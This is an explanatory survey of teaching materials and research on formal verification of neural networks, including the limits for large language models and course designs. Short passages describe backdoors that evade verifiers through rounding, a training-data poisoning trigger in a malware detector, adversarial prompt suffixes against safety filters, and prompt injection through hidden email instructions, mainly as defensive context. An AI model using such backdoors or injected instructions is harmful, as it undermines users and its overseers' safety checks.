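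Marabou produces a certificate of unsatisfiability when run with the option `--prove-unsat`. The certificate is a tree that records the case splits, with a list of numbers at each leaf. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) explains the numbers using the Farkas lemma, a theorem about systems of linear constraints. If the constraints at a leaf contradict one another, some weighted sum of the equations makes the contradiction obvious.

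The example network shows how. Marabou adds a variable a = h − z for each ReLU, which is zero when the ReLU is active. The equations are:

1. x1 + x2 − z1 = 0
2. x1 − x2 − z2 = 0
3. h1 − z1 − a1 = 0
4. h2 − z2 − a2 = 0
5. h1 + h2 − y = 0

The search for a counterexample to y ≤ 2.5 requires y ≥ 2.5. Each h is at most 2.

| Case | Weights for equations 1 to 5 | Weighted sum, which must be 0 | Its largest possible value |
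|---|---|---|---|
| z1 ≤ 0, so h1 = 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 | h1 + h2 − y | 0 + 2 − 2.5 = −0.5 |
| z1 ≥ 0 and z2 ≤ 0, so h2 = 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 | h1 + h2 − y | 2 + 0 − 2.5 = −0.5 |
| both ≥ 0, so a1 = a2 = 0 | 1, 1, −1, −1, 1 | 2·x1 + a1 + a2 − y | 2 + 0 + 0 − 2.5 = −0.5 |

In every case, a sum that must be zero is at most −0.5, which is impossible. The checker only multiplies, adds and confirms that the cases cover everything, regardless of how Marabou found the weights. It also needs one extra rule, because the bound h ≤ 2 follows from z ≤ 2 through the ReLU and not from the equations alone.

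Certificates can be very large. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) points out that their size depends on the number of splits, which can grow exponentially with the number of neurons. The flag also doesn't work with Marabou's parallel mode.

The checker has to be trustworthy too. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025) report in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* that Marabou's built-in checker is written in C++ and uses floating-point arithmetic, so rounding could affect it. A second checker, written in the language Imandra, uses exact arithmetic but runs more slowly. *PICID* (2025) translates Marabou's certificates into Alethe, a proof format for general logic solvers, so that they can be checked against a standard statement of the problem.

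### How TorchLean checks a bound from elsewhere

TorchLean's examples are for students who have Lean installed. One of them builds a small network, takes the box of inputs within 0.1 of the point (0.5, 0.8), and prints the output bounds computed with interval arithmetic and with CROWN. The text also explains that failing to prove a property with a bound does not show that the property is false.

Another command, `abcrown-leaf`, reads a file of bounds from an external verifier. Suppose the verifier has cut the example square into the three strips from the section on bound propagation, where y is at most 1.33, 1.8 and 2.4. The file would give 1.17, 0.7 and 0.1 as lower bounds on 2.5 − y. Lean checks that each strip lies inside the square, that the lists have matching lengths, and that each strip has a declared bound above its threshold, which is zero here.

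Lean doesn't recompute the bounds. If a faulty verifier reported a lower bound of 0.1 for 1.5 − y, the file would pass, although the input (1, 0) gives −0.5. The three conditions also don't require the strips to cover the whole square, so a file containing only the first strip would pass too. This command checks that a file is consistent with itself, but a student who sees "verified" in Lean could easily assume it checks more.

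George and colleagues also describe a much stronger check. Here the certificate includes the interval at every node, the lines above and below it, the slopes, and any case splits. Lean repeats each step and accepts the certificate only if the results agree. For the example network, it would recompute the lines h ≤ 0.5z + 1 and the substitution that leads to y ≤ x1 + 2. Lean can skip the computationally heavy search for good slopes because every lower slope between 0 and 1 is valid. The intended theorem is that if the check succeeds, the network has the property.

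External search still proves more than TorchLean does alone. On 30 robustness queries about handwritten digits, intervals in Lean proved none, CROWN in Lean proved six, and an external optimiser proved 13. The optimiser's results count as TorchLean proofs only once Lean has checked the exported files. The Lean runs also used Lean's fast built-in floating-point numbers, which weakens their results because Lean's kernel, the small program that checks its proofs, cannot verify calculations with these numbers.

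### Specifications in everyday units

Networks rarely take raw measurements as input. The aircraft networks expect scaled numbers, so a distance between 1,500 and 1,800 becomes an input between about −0.3035 and −0.2986. A VNN-LIB file has to use the scaled numbers, and Cordeiro and colleagues add that a robustness property which takes one line of mathematics can fill a couple of thousand lines. In Vehicle, the student writes the scaling as a function and then states the property in the original units. The example query needs no scaling and is short:

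```
type Input = Tensor Real [2]

@network
example : Input -> Tensor Real [1]

inSquare : Input -> Bool
inSquare x = forall i . -1 <= x ! i <= 1

@property
bounded : Bool
bounded = forall x . inSquare x => example x ! 0 <= 2.5
```

Vehicle checks the sizes of lists first, so a reference to a third input would fail before verification began. It then negates the property and passes it to Marabou.

The main exercise concerns the rule that the system must not report "clear of conflict" when an intruder is straight ahead and approaching. Marabou finds a counterexample for one network, and Vehicle prints it: distance 1799.99, angle 0.057, intruder heading 3.09999732, and speeds 980 and 960. Katz and colleagues left that network out when they proved the rule for the other 42, so the counterexample is consistent with the Reluplex results.

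But the printed input is not quite a counterexample, because its heading is about 0.0000027 below the specification's minimum of 3.10. Rounding or a tolerance inside the solver probably caused this. The network may well break the rule at exactly 3.10 too, but the printed input does not prove it.

The tutorial also labels distances as metres and speeds as metres per second, but the networks use feet and feet per second. At 980 metres per second, the aircraft would fly at nearly three times the speed of sound. The labels are only comments, so they don't affect the verdict. But if someone converted the numbers to match the labels, Marabou would check a different property without warning.

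### When the output affects the next input

A neural network used as a controller runs in a loop. It reads a sensor and issues a command, the machine moves, and the sensor takes a new reading. The property to verify therefore concerns every moment of the run, not just one output of the network. The verifier also needs a model of the machine, often written as differential equations.

Tran and colleagues use their tool NNV to teach the approach that follows sets of states through time. The student loads a controlled system, specifies the unsafe region, and computes all the states the system could reach at each step. The two-page plan sets aside an hour for this part, after an hour of overview and an hour on networks alone. The examples come from aircraft, road vehicles and ships.

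Small overestimates can grow quickly in a loop. Suppose a position p starts in [−1, 1] and the controller subtracts p/2 at every step, which a network with two ReLUs can compute exactly. The position then halves at each step. Interval analysis ignores the dependence between the position and the correction, so it gives [−1.5, 1.5] after one step and about [−58, 58] after ten. The true range after ten steps is about [−0.001, 0.001]. NNV therefore offers star sets, which track how quantities depend on one another and are essentially the polyhedra in Albarghouthi's book.

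Following sets of states through time covers only a fixed number of steps. Covering every step requires an invariant, as it does for ordinary programs with loops. Vehicle's *Exporting to Agda* gives a good example, in which a car drives along a road 6 metres wide in a changing cross-wind. The wind changes by at most 1 m/s per step, and the sensor is off by at most 0.25 m. The full proof is in a separate file, but the argument is short enough to reconstruct.

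Let p be the car's distance from the middle of the road, v its sideways velocity and w the wind. In each one-second step the wind changes, the car moves by v + w, and the controller adds a correction c to v. The invariant is that p + v + w stays strictly between −2 and 2.

1. The new position is p + v + w plus the change in wind, so it lies between −3 and 3. The car is still on the road.
2. Both sensor readings, the new s′ and the old s, therefore lie between −3.25 and 3.25.
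3. For such readings, Marabou has proved that c + 2s′ − s lies between −1.25 and 1.25.
4. The new value of p + v + w equals c + 2p′ − p, where p′ is the new position. Sensor errors change this by at most 2 × 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.75, so it lies between −2 and 2 again.

A car that starts in the middle, with no wind and no sideways motion, satisfies the invariant and so never leaves the road. The verifier only had to prove step 3, a statement about one run of the network. Finding that statement takes more thought than checking it, and the chapter doesn't explain where the 1.25 comes from.

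Vehicle exports step 3 to the proof assistant Agda, where the user proves the rest. For step 3, Agda looks up the stored result of the Marabou run and has no certificate to check, so an error in Marabou would carry over into the proof about the car.

### What the tools leave out

All these verifiers analyze a network that computes with exact real numbers, but the computer running the network rounds. In the example network, y is at least x1 + x2, so over the real numbers y is greater than x2 whenever x1 is positive. But with x1 = 0.00000005 and x2 = 1, a computer using 32-bit numbers rounds x1 + x2 to 1, so y equals x2 and the property fails.

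Researchers have exploited the gap between real and floating-point arithmetic. Cordeiro and colleagues describe an algorithm by Jia and Rinard that searches for floating-point counterexamples to properties that a verifier has proved over the reals. Zombori and colleagues built networks with backdoors that a verifier misses if it ignores rounding. The opposite error also occurs, and some counterexamples on competition benchmarks disappeared when the actual program ran. Liu and colleagues leave floating point out of their survey, though they saw numerical instability in two of their own solvers.

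Stating the number format is not enough to fix this, because the result of a sum also depends on the order of the additions, which ONNX files don't specify. TorchLean defines 32-bit arithmetic inside Lean, including signed zeros and overflow, so that proofs can refer to it. But in a search for points where a controller's stability condition fails, the Lean version took about 1,212 seconds, compared with about 0.015 seconds for ordinary Python. The proofs still don't cover code that runs on a graphics processor.

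The file may also differ from the program in more ordinary ways. George and colleagues note that exporting a model by recording one run can lose branches that this run didn't take. The ONNX documentation defines convolution, the basic operation of image networks, in a single sentence with no formula. A bias added along the wrong axis can still produce a plausible table of numbers, and a verifier would then certify the wrong function. Vehicle's *Verifying a specification* warns that the tool loads the network from disk repeatedly and doesn't detect changes to the file during a run.

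Students run into unsupported layers as soon as they try their own models. Liu and colleagues' package handles only fully connected networks, in which every neuron feeds every neuron of the next layer. A verifier's developers usually have to write a new module for each new kind of layer, which Cordeiro and colleagues call tedious and error-prone. TorchLean needs a definition, a derivative rule and a bounding rule for each operation, so its verified part is much smaller than PyTorch.

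### Which of them still run

Isac's tutorial is the newest and the safest choice for a course today. Its software installs with one command, although Isac calls the online documentation of the Python interface outdated. VNN-LIB is also getting a major update to version 2.0, so property files like the one above may need rewriting.

Vehicle's tutorial depends on Marabou, the only verifier that Vehicle's *Verifier Backends* lists as supported. TorchLean, which dates from 2026, includes a sample certificate, so the checking commands don't require a separate verifier.

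The older two are less certain. The documentation for Liu and colleagues' package still shows Julia 1.0 and lists restrictions to be lifted "in the future". ModelVerification.jl, a later toolbox, requires Julia 1.5 or newer and includes benchmarks from the 2023 competition, so it is a better starting point for students experimenting in Julia. The survey's listings are still useful to read. Tran and colleagues planned their session around demonstrations in a browser, and CodeOcean hosts a public copy of NNV 2.0 from 2023. Students need Matlab to run NNV on their own machines.

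## How the texts explain the limits for large language models

A large language model is a neural network that continues a text by predicting one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The largest have many billions of parameters. Nobody can verify such a model the way Marabou verifies an aircraft network. The teaching texts agree on this, but they give different figures for how large a network can be verified, and only some explain the limit.

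### What the texts say about size

*Introduction to Neural Network Verification* ends with a chapter on open problems, which mentions networks with billions of parameters. It explains that verification lags behind because constraint-based methods scale poorly and abstraction-based methods lose precision with every operation. Singh and colleagues discuss large language models explicitly. They write that interval methods and CROWN could in theory run on very large models, but the bounds would be too wide to prove anything.

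Three pages of Ma's guide also discuss these limits. *Verification Scalability* gives the longest list of causes, *Beyond Feedforward* explains why transformers are hard to verify, and *Verification Taxonomy* compares methods by the largest network each can handle.

| Text | Size it mentions | Names language models? | Causes it gives |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* | billions of parameters in modern networks | no | solvers scale poorly, abstraction loses precision |
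| Singh and colleagues | up to a million neurons verified | yes | vacuous bounds, memory, unsupported designs |
| *Verification Scalability* | tens of thousands of parameters verified | no, only transformers | NP-completeness, depth, width, number of inputs, attention |
| *Verification Taxonomy* | thousands of neurons verified tightly | yes | NP-completeness, activations other than ReLU |
| Bollig | millions of parameters in modern networks | yes, BERT and GPT | none, since the notes leave scale aside |

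The texts give conflicting figures for network size, even within a single text. Singh and colleagues first write of "millions of neurons, or more than 100 layers", but their list of sources gives up to a million neurons for one work and more than 100 layers for another. *Verification Taxonomy* gives a figure of millions of neurons for CROWN, while *Verification Scalability* reports success only on networks with up to tens of thousands of parameters.

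Much of this disagreement comes from two meanings of "handle". A method may finish on a large network and return useless bounds, or it may finish and prove something. The property matters as much as the network. One demonstration uses VGG16, an image classifier with about 138 million parameters, and considers only images of the form

original + a × noise, with a at most 2 × 10⁻⁸

The noise pattern is fixed, so only one number varies, and only by a tiny amount. Over such a small set of inputs, the input to almost every ReLU keeps the same sign, so the network is nearly affine. The proof is valid for a very large network, but it covers far fewer inputs than a proof that lets every pixel change.

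*Verification Taxonomy* also has a misleading column. It lists certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a change of 8/255 as about 55 per cent for CROWN and about 65 per cent for branch and bound, but the best networks in the section on certified training reached 36 to 40 per cent. Certified accuracy also depends on the network being verified, so it can't be given for a verifier alone.

A language model needs a separate set of bounds for every token, because it computes new activations for each one. The largest version of Llama 2, an open model from 2023 with 70 billion parameters, has 80 layers, each with a feed-forward part of 28,672 neurons. This comes to about 2.3 million neurons for one token and 2.3 billion for a text of 1,000 tokens. The million neurons that Singh and colleagues report are less than half the number for a single token.

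### Depth and memory

*Verification Scalability* gives the approximation error as roughly a constant times the number of layers, so a network with 50 layers has about ten times the error of one with five. The page adds that the relationship isn't always linear, but it doesn't say how much larger the error can be.

Interval bounds can become very loose in deep networks, as the first layer of the example network shows. Dividing its weights by √2 gives z1 = (x1 + x2)/√2 and z2 = (x1 − x2)/√2. Applying this layer twice returns the original input, so a stack of 100 such layers without ReLUs outputs exactly x1 and x2, both in [−1, 1]. Interval analysis widens the range by a factor of √2 at every layer, so after 100 layers its bounds are about ±10^15.

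CROWN would be exact on this stack because it substitutes back to the input. Its errors come from the ReLUs. If a ReLU's input lies in [−r, r], CROWN's upper line is r/2 above the curve at zero, so wider input bounds cause a larger error, which widens the bounds for the next layer. If each layer made the bounds 20 per cent wider than necessary, they would be about 2.5 times as wide as necessary after five layers and about 9,100 times as wide after 50.

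In *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026) measured how quickly interval errors spread. They bounded networks for handwritten digits twice, once with ordinary CROWN and once with a version that uses interval bounds for some inner neurons. Each layer had 256 neurons, and each pixel could change by up to 0.02.

| Layers | Largest difference in the lower bounds | Largest difference in the upper bounds |
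|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.00000006 | 0.00000006 |
| 4 | 5.64 | 3.98 |
| 6 | 792 | 750 |

Both versions are sound, but a bound that is off by several hundred will hardly ever prove which digit scores highest.

The paper tests two ways to save memory, both borrowed from the training of large models. Bound propagation normally keeps all its matrices on one graphics processor, and the weights of a single layer with 4,096 inputs and 262,144 neurons already take about 4 gigabytes. Splitting both the weights and the bound matrices across two processors halved peak memory, but it required the interval shortcut, which caused the errors in the table. Splitting only the stored weights, and reassembling each matrix just before use, gave exactly the same bounds as a single processor and reduced peak memory by 34 to 39 per cent on wide networks.

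During branch and bound, the slopes that α-CROWN optimises took more memory than the weights and became the main obstacle. Each neuron that the verifier bounds can have its own slope for every earlier ReLU, so for two neighbouring layers of 10,000 neurons, the lower bounds alone need 100 million slopes. More processors can spread this load, but they don't make the bounds tighter.

### Why attention makes it worse

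In the feed-forward networks of the earlier sections, an affine layer multiplies uncertain numbers by fixed weights, whereas an attention head multiplies uncertain numbers by each other, because the query and the key both depend on the input. If the query and the key are the same number x in [−1, 1], the score is x², which lies in [0, 1], but interval analysis treats the two factors as unrelated and returns the wider interval [−1, 1].

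Linear bounds do not solve this. For any q and k in [−1, 1], the product (1 − q)(1 − k) is never negative, which gives

q·k ≥ q + k − 1

For q and k between −1 and 1, q + k − 1 is a valid lower bound on qk, of the kind that CROWN needs. When q = k = x, it becomes 2x − 1, which falls to −3 at x = −1. This is looser than the interval bound of −1, even though the linear bound uses the fact that q and k are equal. Averaging it with the matching bound −q − k − 1 gives −1 again, but the true minimum is 0.

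The head then turns its scores into weights with softmax. With two scores, each anywhere in [−1, 1], the first weight is 1/(1 + e^(s2 − s1)) and can range from 0.12 to 0.88, so the verifier can no longer determine which position the head attends to.

Interval analysis also doesn't account for the weights summing to 1. If both positions hold the value 1, their weighted average is always 1, but interval analysis lets each weight vary independently between 0.12 and 0.88 and returns [0.24, 1.76]. The error grows with the length of the text. For 1,000 positions that all hold the value 1, it returns about [0.14, 7.3], and if the scores range over [−3, 3], the upper bound rises to about 288.

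*Beyond Feedforward* adds that attention compares every pair of positions, so the computation grows with the square of the text's length N. Some ways of computing bounds need on the order of N⁴ steps, which for 100 tokens means 100 million instead of 10,000. Layer normalisation, which rescales the numbers inside the network, is also difficult to bound because it divides by an uncertain spread. For example, a number in [1, 2] divided by one in [0.5, 2] can give anything from 0.5 to 4. *Beyond Feedforward* wrongly attributes this difficulty to layer normalisation coupling all positions in a sequence, but a standard transformer normalises each position's vector separately.

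The same page states that no general-purpose transformer verifier exists. The library auto_LiRPA does accept transformers and compute bounds for them automatically, but the bounds become too loose to be useful as the model grows.

### Small changes to a text

Local robustness requires a definition of a nearby input. Pixels can change by any amount, but a token can only be replaced by another token. The usual workaround is to let the list of numbers that represents a word vary within a small radius. Suppose "good" is represented by (1, 0) and its nearest neighbour, "great", by (0.8, 0.3), about 0.36 away. A proof for a radius of 0.1 then covers no sentence except the original. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* warns that distances of this kind make little sense for natural language and source code.

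An attacker can also add text to the end of a prompt. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^94 possible 20-token endings. Most of the resulting prompts look nothing like the original, so no small region contains them.

Even a perfect proof about ordinary inputs can miss a weakness introduced in training. The book describes an attack on a malware detector in which someone adds the line `print("LOL")` to many of the harmless programs in the detector's training data. The detector learns to treat the line as a sign of safety and lets through malware that contains it. A proof that the detector is robust around programs without the line does not cover programs with it. The same concern applies to language models because they learn from vast amounts of text written by strangers.

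### One token at a time

A classifier runs once, but a language model runs again for every token it produces. Bollig defines this process using a function that takes the input and the output so far and returns the next symbol. The program appends that symbol and calls the function again until an end symbol appears. If it never does, the output is undefined.

A tiny change in the scores can change which token ranks first, and the model then continues from a different text. When the bounds on the scores don't show which of two tokens ranks higher, a verifier has to follow both. After ten such steps it has 1,024 texts to consider, and after 100 it has about 10^30.

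Many systems also choose tokens at random, using the model's probabilities. Softmax gives every token a nonzero probability, so it doesn't help to ask whether a bad output can occur. A useful property has to limit how likely one is.

### What would the postcondition be?

The texts give no formula for a property such as "the answer is harmless", which is as hard to define mathematically as "the image shows a dog". *Beyond Feedforward* raises the question of what it would mean to verify a generative model. Singh and colleagues' notation f(φ) ⊆ ψ allows the output to be the tokens of a language model, but a description of the set ψ of harmless answers is missing.

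Some weaker postconditions are easy to state formally, such as "the output follows this data format" or "the output never contains this password". The password condition would still allow a model to spell the password backwards. A second network could label texts as harmful or harmless, but a proof would then show only that this network labels the output harmless, and the network can be wrong.

Albarghouthi's idea of consistency goes further and does not require a definition of truth. An image recogniser should not report that A is on top of B, B on top of C, and C on top of A. The same rule could apply to a language model that ranks three people by height, whatever their real heights. As with the book's house-price property, checking this rule requires comparing several runs of the model.

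### What the yearly competition has reached

The yearly competition VNN-COMP tests the limits of verifiers on networks that other people supply. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on the latest round, held in Lisbon. The organisers ran every tool on the same kind of cloud hardware, with settings that its developers chose, and compared scalability and speed. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that eight teams took part in the previous round, on 16 regular and 9 extended benchmarks.

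Alpha-beta-CROWN won every round of the neural network verification competition VNN-COMP from 2021 to 2024. One of the harder benchmark sets from 2024 contains residual networks that sort small photographs into 100 categories. Vorobyov and Ilyushin obtained a complete proof for one of the larger networks with their memory-saving method.

The competition has also included VGG16, which has 138 million parameters, but the vision transformers in its benchmark set have only two or three layers and fewer than 100,000 parameters. The property to be verified for these transformers is local robustness to a pixel change of 1/255.

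The closest benchmark to a chatbot is safeNLP, from the 2024 round. It tests a filter that must recognise, for example, when a user asks whether they are talking to a machine. A language model first turns each sentence into 30 numbers, and a small network with about 4,000 parameters then makes the decision. Verifiers prove that this small network gives the right answer at every point in boxes around known sentences. The proof doesn't cover the language model, so there is no guarantee that a new phrasing of the question will fall inside one of the boxes.

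### Transformers that verifiers have handled

*Fast and Precise Certification of Transformers* (Bonaert, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2021) adds rules for products and softmax to the zonotopes from Albarghouthi's book. The networks it verifies classify the sentiment of short texts and have up to 12 layers, but their internal vectors are small. The proofs cover replacing words with synonyms and changing a word's representation within radii up to 28 times larger than earlier methods could certify. They show that a single label stays the same, as robustness proofs do for image classifiers.

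A different line of work proves how accurate a model is over all its inputs. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Gross and colleagues studied one-layer transformers that find the largest of several numbers, the task Bollig solves with a hand-built attention head. Four numbers from 0 to 63 give 64⁴ inputs, about 16.8 million. Running the model on all of them would prove its accuracy, but the researchers wanted a shorter proof. A proof can skip most of the cases by using an account of how the model finds the maximum, and a more faithful account gives a tighter bound on accuracy.

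This approach avoids both the tiny neighbourhoods and the missing specification, because the right answer is defined. But it depends on people understanding the model. Gross and colleagues found that small unexplained errors add up across the parts of the network and weaken the bound, and larger models have many more parts.

### Guarantees for large models that avoid the inside

Most work on full-size language models no longer involves bounding every neuron. It treats the model as a black box and either bounds a probability or builds a system around the model.

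Singh and colleagues point to black-box verifiers, which collect a model's outputs and derive probabilistic guarantees from them. *Certifying Counterfactual Bias in LLMs* (Chaudhary, Hu and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to prompts that differ only in the demographic group they mention. It draws prompts at random from a stated distribution, checks the answers for bias, and calculates a range for the probability of an unbiased answer. If 50 sampled prompts all pass, the failure rate is below about 5.8 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. Showing a rate below one in a million would take about three million samples without a failure. The result holds only for prompts drawn at random from the chosen distribution, so it doesn't cover an attacker who picks prompts deliberately.

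**Exact probabilities.** *BEAVER* (2025) bounds the same kind of probability without sampling error, for one prompt at a time. A language model computes the probability of every possible next token, so a program can add these up. Suppose the answer must not contain a certain word. In the first step, the model ends its answer safely with probability 0.6, produces the forbidden word with probability 0.1, and continues in some other way with probability 0.3. The probability of a good answer is therefore between 0.6 and 0.9. The program then examines the continuation, which ends safely half of the time and produces the forbidden word a fifth of the time. This adds 0.15 to the safe total and 0.06 to the unsafe one, so the range shrinks to between 0.75 and 0.84. The program can stop at any time with a valid range. The method requires a rule that, once broken, stays broken however the text continues.

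*Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) proves that a filter can still catch certain harmful prompts after an attacker has altered them. Suppose the filter recognises a prompt as harmful, and an attacker adds up to 20 tokens to the end to disguise it. The defence runs the filter on the full text and on the 20 versions that remain after deleting the last token, the last two, and so on. One of these 21 texts is the original prompt, so the filter catches it. The 21 runs cover all 10^94 possible endings. If the attacker can insert tokens anywhere, the defence needs far more runs, such as 166,751 for a text of 100 tokens with up to three insertions. More runs also mean more chances to reject a harmless prompt by mistake, and the proof doesn't cover harmful prompts that the filter would miss even without the added tokens.

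**Restricting outputs and actions.** A program can remove every token that would break a required format before the model chooses one, so the output follows the format up to the point where it stops, whatever the weights are. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) extends this principle to models that use tools. Its system, CaMeL, turns the user's request into a small program before it reads any outside data. An email that contains hidden instructions can then supply a value to the program but cannot add steps, and a set of rules restricts where each value may go. CaMeL completed 77 per cent of a standard set of tasks, compared with 84 per cent for a system without the defence.

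| Approach | What it establishes | Kind of guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Zonotopes for transformers | one label stays the same for all nearby texts | proof about a small network |
| Chaudhary and colleagues | how often random prompts get unbiased answers | probability, with a confidence level |
| *BEAVER* | how likely one prompt is to break a rule | probability, with certain bounds |
| Kumar and colleagues | a known harmful prompt stays blocked when disguised | proof about a filter |
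| CaMeL | outside data cannot add steps to a task | restriction from outside |

Except for the first, these guarantees do not weaken as the model grows, which is their main advantage over bound propagation. Randomized smoothing shares this advantage, and *Verification Taxonomy* lists its maximum network size as unlimited, but the usual theorem for smoothing needs a distance between inputs, which text lacks.

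### Could proofs ever cover a model's safety?

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) argues that formal safety guarantees for AI are possible. It proposes three components: a mathematical model of the world, a specification of what counts as safe in that model, and a verifier that proves that the AI system meets the specification. The proof doesn't have to cover a language model's weights, because the language model could write a small controller for the verifier to check. For example, the proof in Vehicle's tutorial about a car in a cross-wind would still hold if a language model had designed the steering. Supporters also expect AI systems to write the proofs, since a small checker can confirm a proof regardless of who wrote it.

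Dickson (2024) argues against this in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*. A proof is about symbols, so its conclusions hold in the physical world only as far as the model of that world is accurate. For example, the proof for the same car assumes that the wind changes by at most 1 m/s per step. If a gust changes it by 2 m/s, the car can end up almost 4 metres from the middle of a road that extends 3 metres to each side, even though the proof remains formally correct. Engineers can measure wind and add a margin, but no model of comparable quality exists for the effects of a conversation on a person or of a new substance on a body.

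Ma's guide instead bases its pessimism on the difficulty of the computation, and calls the conflict between scale and tightness "a mathematical certainty". That is too strong, because NP-completeness concerns only the hardest networks, and Baader and colleagues proved that easily verified networks exist. Nobody knows how to find such networks at a reasonable size without losing accuracy, so the computational obstacle looks severe for language models, though no theorem shows that it is unavoidable.

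*Beyond Feedforward* recommends avoiding transformers where possible, or verifying a simpler substitute that captures the model's essential behaviour. Avoiding transformers does not help developers whose product is a language model. Verifying a substitute guarantees something about the original model only if one also proves that the two agree, and that proof involves the large model again.

Faster verifiers would not settle the dispute, because the specification would still be missing. An instant, complete verifier could prove that a model never emits a given string or that its answers are consistent. But the sentence "take two tablets" can help one patient and harm another who typed the same question. A set of acceptable texts cannot distinguish these cases, so the specification has to include facts about the reader. This supports both Dalrymple and colleagues' demand for a world model and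 Dickson's doubt that anyone can build one for open-ended use.

The two sides come closest to agreeing about systems that can take harmful actions only through a few functions. If an assistant can move money only through one payment function, that function can enforce a limit, and ordinary program verification can prove that the limit holds for every output the model might produce. Advice, persuasion and instructions don't pass through such a function, so those who argue for proofs still have no property to prove for them.

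## What students gain from learning verification

Nobody seems to have measured what students learn from a course on neural network verification. Teachers have published course plans and opinions, and a few researchers have studied students of formal methods, the wider field of proving programs correct. Only some of that evidence applies to neural networks.

### Heriot-Watt in 2019

The fullest first-hand account is *Neural Network Verification for the Masses (of AI graduates)* (2019), by Komendantskaya, Stewart and colleagues, who supervised master's students at Heriot-Watt University in Edinburgh. The account is now dated, as they wrote it two years before Albarghouthi's book appeared and complained of a shortage of accessible tools and teaching materials. Heriot-Watt had more than a dozen master's degrees in AI and robotics. Such degrees did not routinely include verification, but many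 students in the 2018–19 intake wanted to write their dissertations on it, so the teachers founded a lab, LAIV, whose seminars and reading groups made up for the missing course. Two projects studied the networks from a 2017 paper that came with a verifier called DLV. The teachers thought DLV was complex enough to challenge a strong student, but feared that debugging it would discourage an average one.

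Most of the account compares three ways to verify a single neuron that computes logical "and". The neuron outputs 1 if its score is at least zero, and training gave it roughly this score:

−0.184 + 0.194·A + 0.195·B

The property is that the output is 1 whenever A and B both lie between 0.7 and 1.5.

The most accessible approach is to call the solver Z3 from Python, which AI students already know. Z3 picks points from a grid inside the region, and Python runs the neuron on each one. Z3 never receives the neuron, so this is testing. It becomes a proof only if someone shows on paper that a neuron that passes at every grid point can't fail between them. Komendantskaya and colleagues say this, and add that the DLV paper lacks such a proof. They also found the link between Z3 and Python fragile. Their program crashed when they asked Z3 for 10 decimal places instead of 20, because Z3 marks a shortened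 number with a question mark, which Python can't read.

Another problem with the printed program is that its grid stops at 0.95, so it tests only 36 points, all in one corner of the region, and never tries the input (1, 1). The property is still true. Both weights are positive, so the score is lowest at (0.7, 0.7), where it is about 0.088. This argument covers the whole region, so the grid is unnecessary.

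A reader of Albarghouthi's Part II would give Z3 the formula for the score and ask for a point in the region at which the score is negative. Z3 would find that none exists, so the student would need neither a grid nor a proof on paper. Komendantskaya and colleagues write that the Python route cannot, in principle, state properties of a network directly. That claim is too strong, although the formula would still be a separate copy of the network that runs in Python.

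With the proof assistant Coq, the student defines the neuron and proves theorems about it in the same language. One short lemma shows that a neuron of this type outputs 0 or 1 whatever its weights. But Coq is slow to learn for someone who has only used Python. Its real numbers are also awkward, so the example uses fractions for the weights and whole numbers for the inputs. Komendantskaya and colleagues report that Coq could not compute the neuron's output for the input (1, 1) and printed hundreds of lines instead. The proof that this output is 1 failed for the same reason.

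Their code suggests a simpler cause. It defines the neuron inside a proof that ends with `Qed`, which makes Coq hide the neuron's contents. Coq then gets stuck when it needs the weights, and the printed output does stop at the neuron's name. Ending the proof with `Defined` should fix this. So Coq computes better than the comparison implies, but the mistake, if anything, supports the complaint that Coq is hard to learn.

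Komendantskaya and colleagues preferred F*, a language from Microsoft that has precise types like Coq's but uses Z3 for arithmetic. The student writes the neuron and the claim that its output is 1 for all inputs of at least 0.7, and the proof is automatic. The F* neuron is still a copy with weights rounded to three decimal places, but the rounding is harmless here because the margin of 0.088 is far larger than the rounding error.

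The account compares languages, and it contains no marks, no questionnaire and no comparison between students who took different routes. Its statements about what students find easy are the teachers' judgements.

None of the tutorials in the earlier sections uses F*, but Vehicle keeps that language's combination of precise types and an automatic solver. Komendantskaya also co-wrote the 2025 paper by Cordeiro and colleagues, which describes Vehicle and CAISAR, a platform that can send one specification to many verifiers. The paper lists five features that a good verification language should have and reports that no existing tool has all five.

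### How courses teach and mark the subject

Most courses on the subject are seminars or electives for master's and doctoral students. The seminar *Formal Verification of Neural Networks* at TUM in Munich requires good knowledge of both logic and machine learning. Each student studies one recent research paper, writes about ten pages on it, gives a 30- to 40-minute talk and reviews two other students' papers.

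*Neural Networks in Formal Verification* (Beckert, Kirsten and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar seminar at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology. Students read the assigned papers, find one or two more, and meet an adviser every two weeks. Half of the topics concern properties of networks, such as fairness or the effect of storing weights with fewer bits. The other half concern using AI to write proofs, specifications and programs.

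The University of Virginia's reading course starts with Albarghouthi's book and moves on to research papers. Students also run verification tools, some of them developed at the university, and do a project that usually applies, evaluates or extends one of them. École Polytechnique offers a small course, worth 2 to 2.5 European credits, to master's students in data science, AI and cyber-physical systems. It also treats explainability and fairness as verification problems.

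Three American courses teach verification as part of a wider subject. The *Seminar in CS* at the University of California, Riverside, covers it together with attacks on AI models. In the syllabus for *Verifiable Machine Learning* at Northeastern University, Everett (2025) expects students to be able to attack a model and implement a verifier for one. The University of Illinois course from autumn 2025 covers trustworthy AI in general.

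| Course | What counts towards the mark |
|---|---|
| TUM | paper 40%, talk 40%, two reviews 20% |
| Karlsruhe, Beckert and colleagues | talk 60%, report 30%, up to 5% each for discussion and for ideas |
| Riverside, UCR | project 50%, paper presentation 30%, discussion 20% |
| Northeastern, Everett | project 50%, homework 25%, participation 25% |
| University of Illinois | project 50%, homework 50% |

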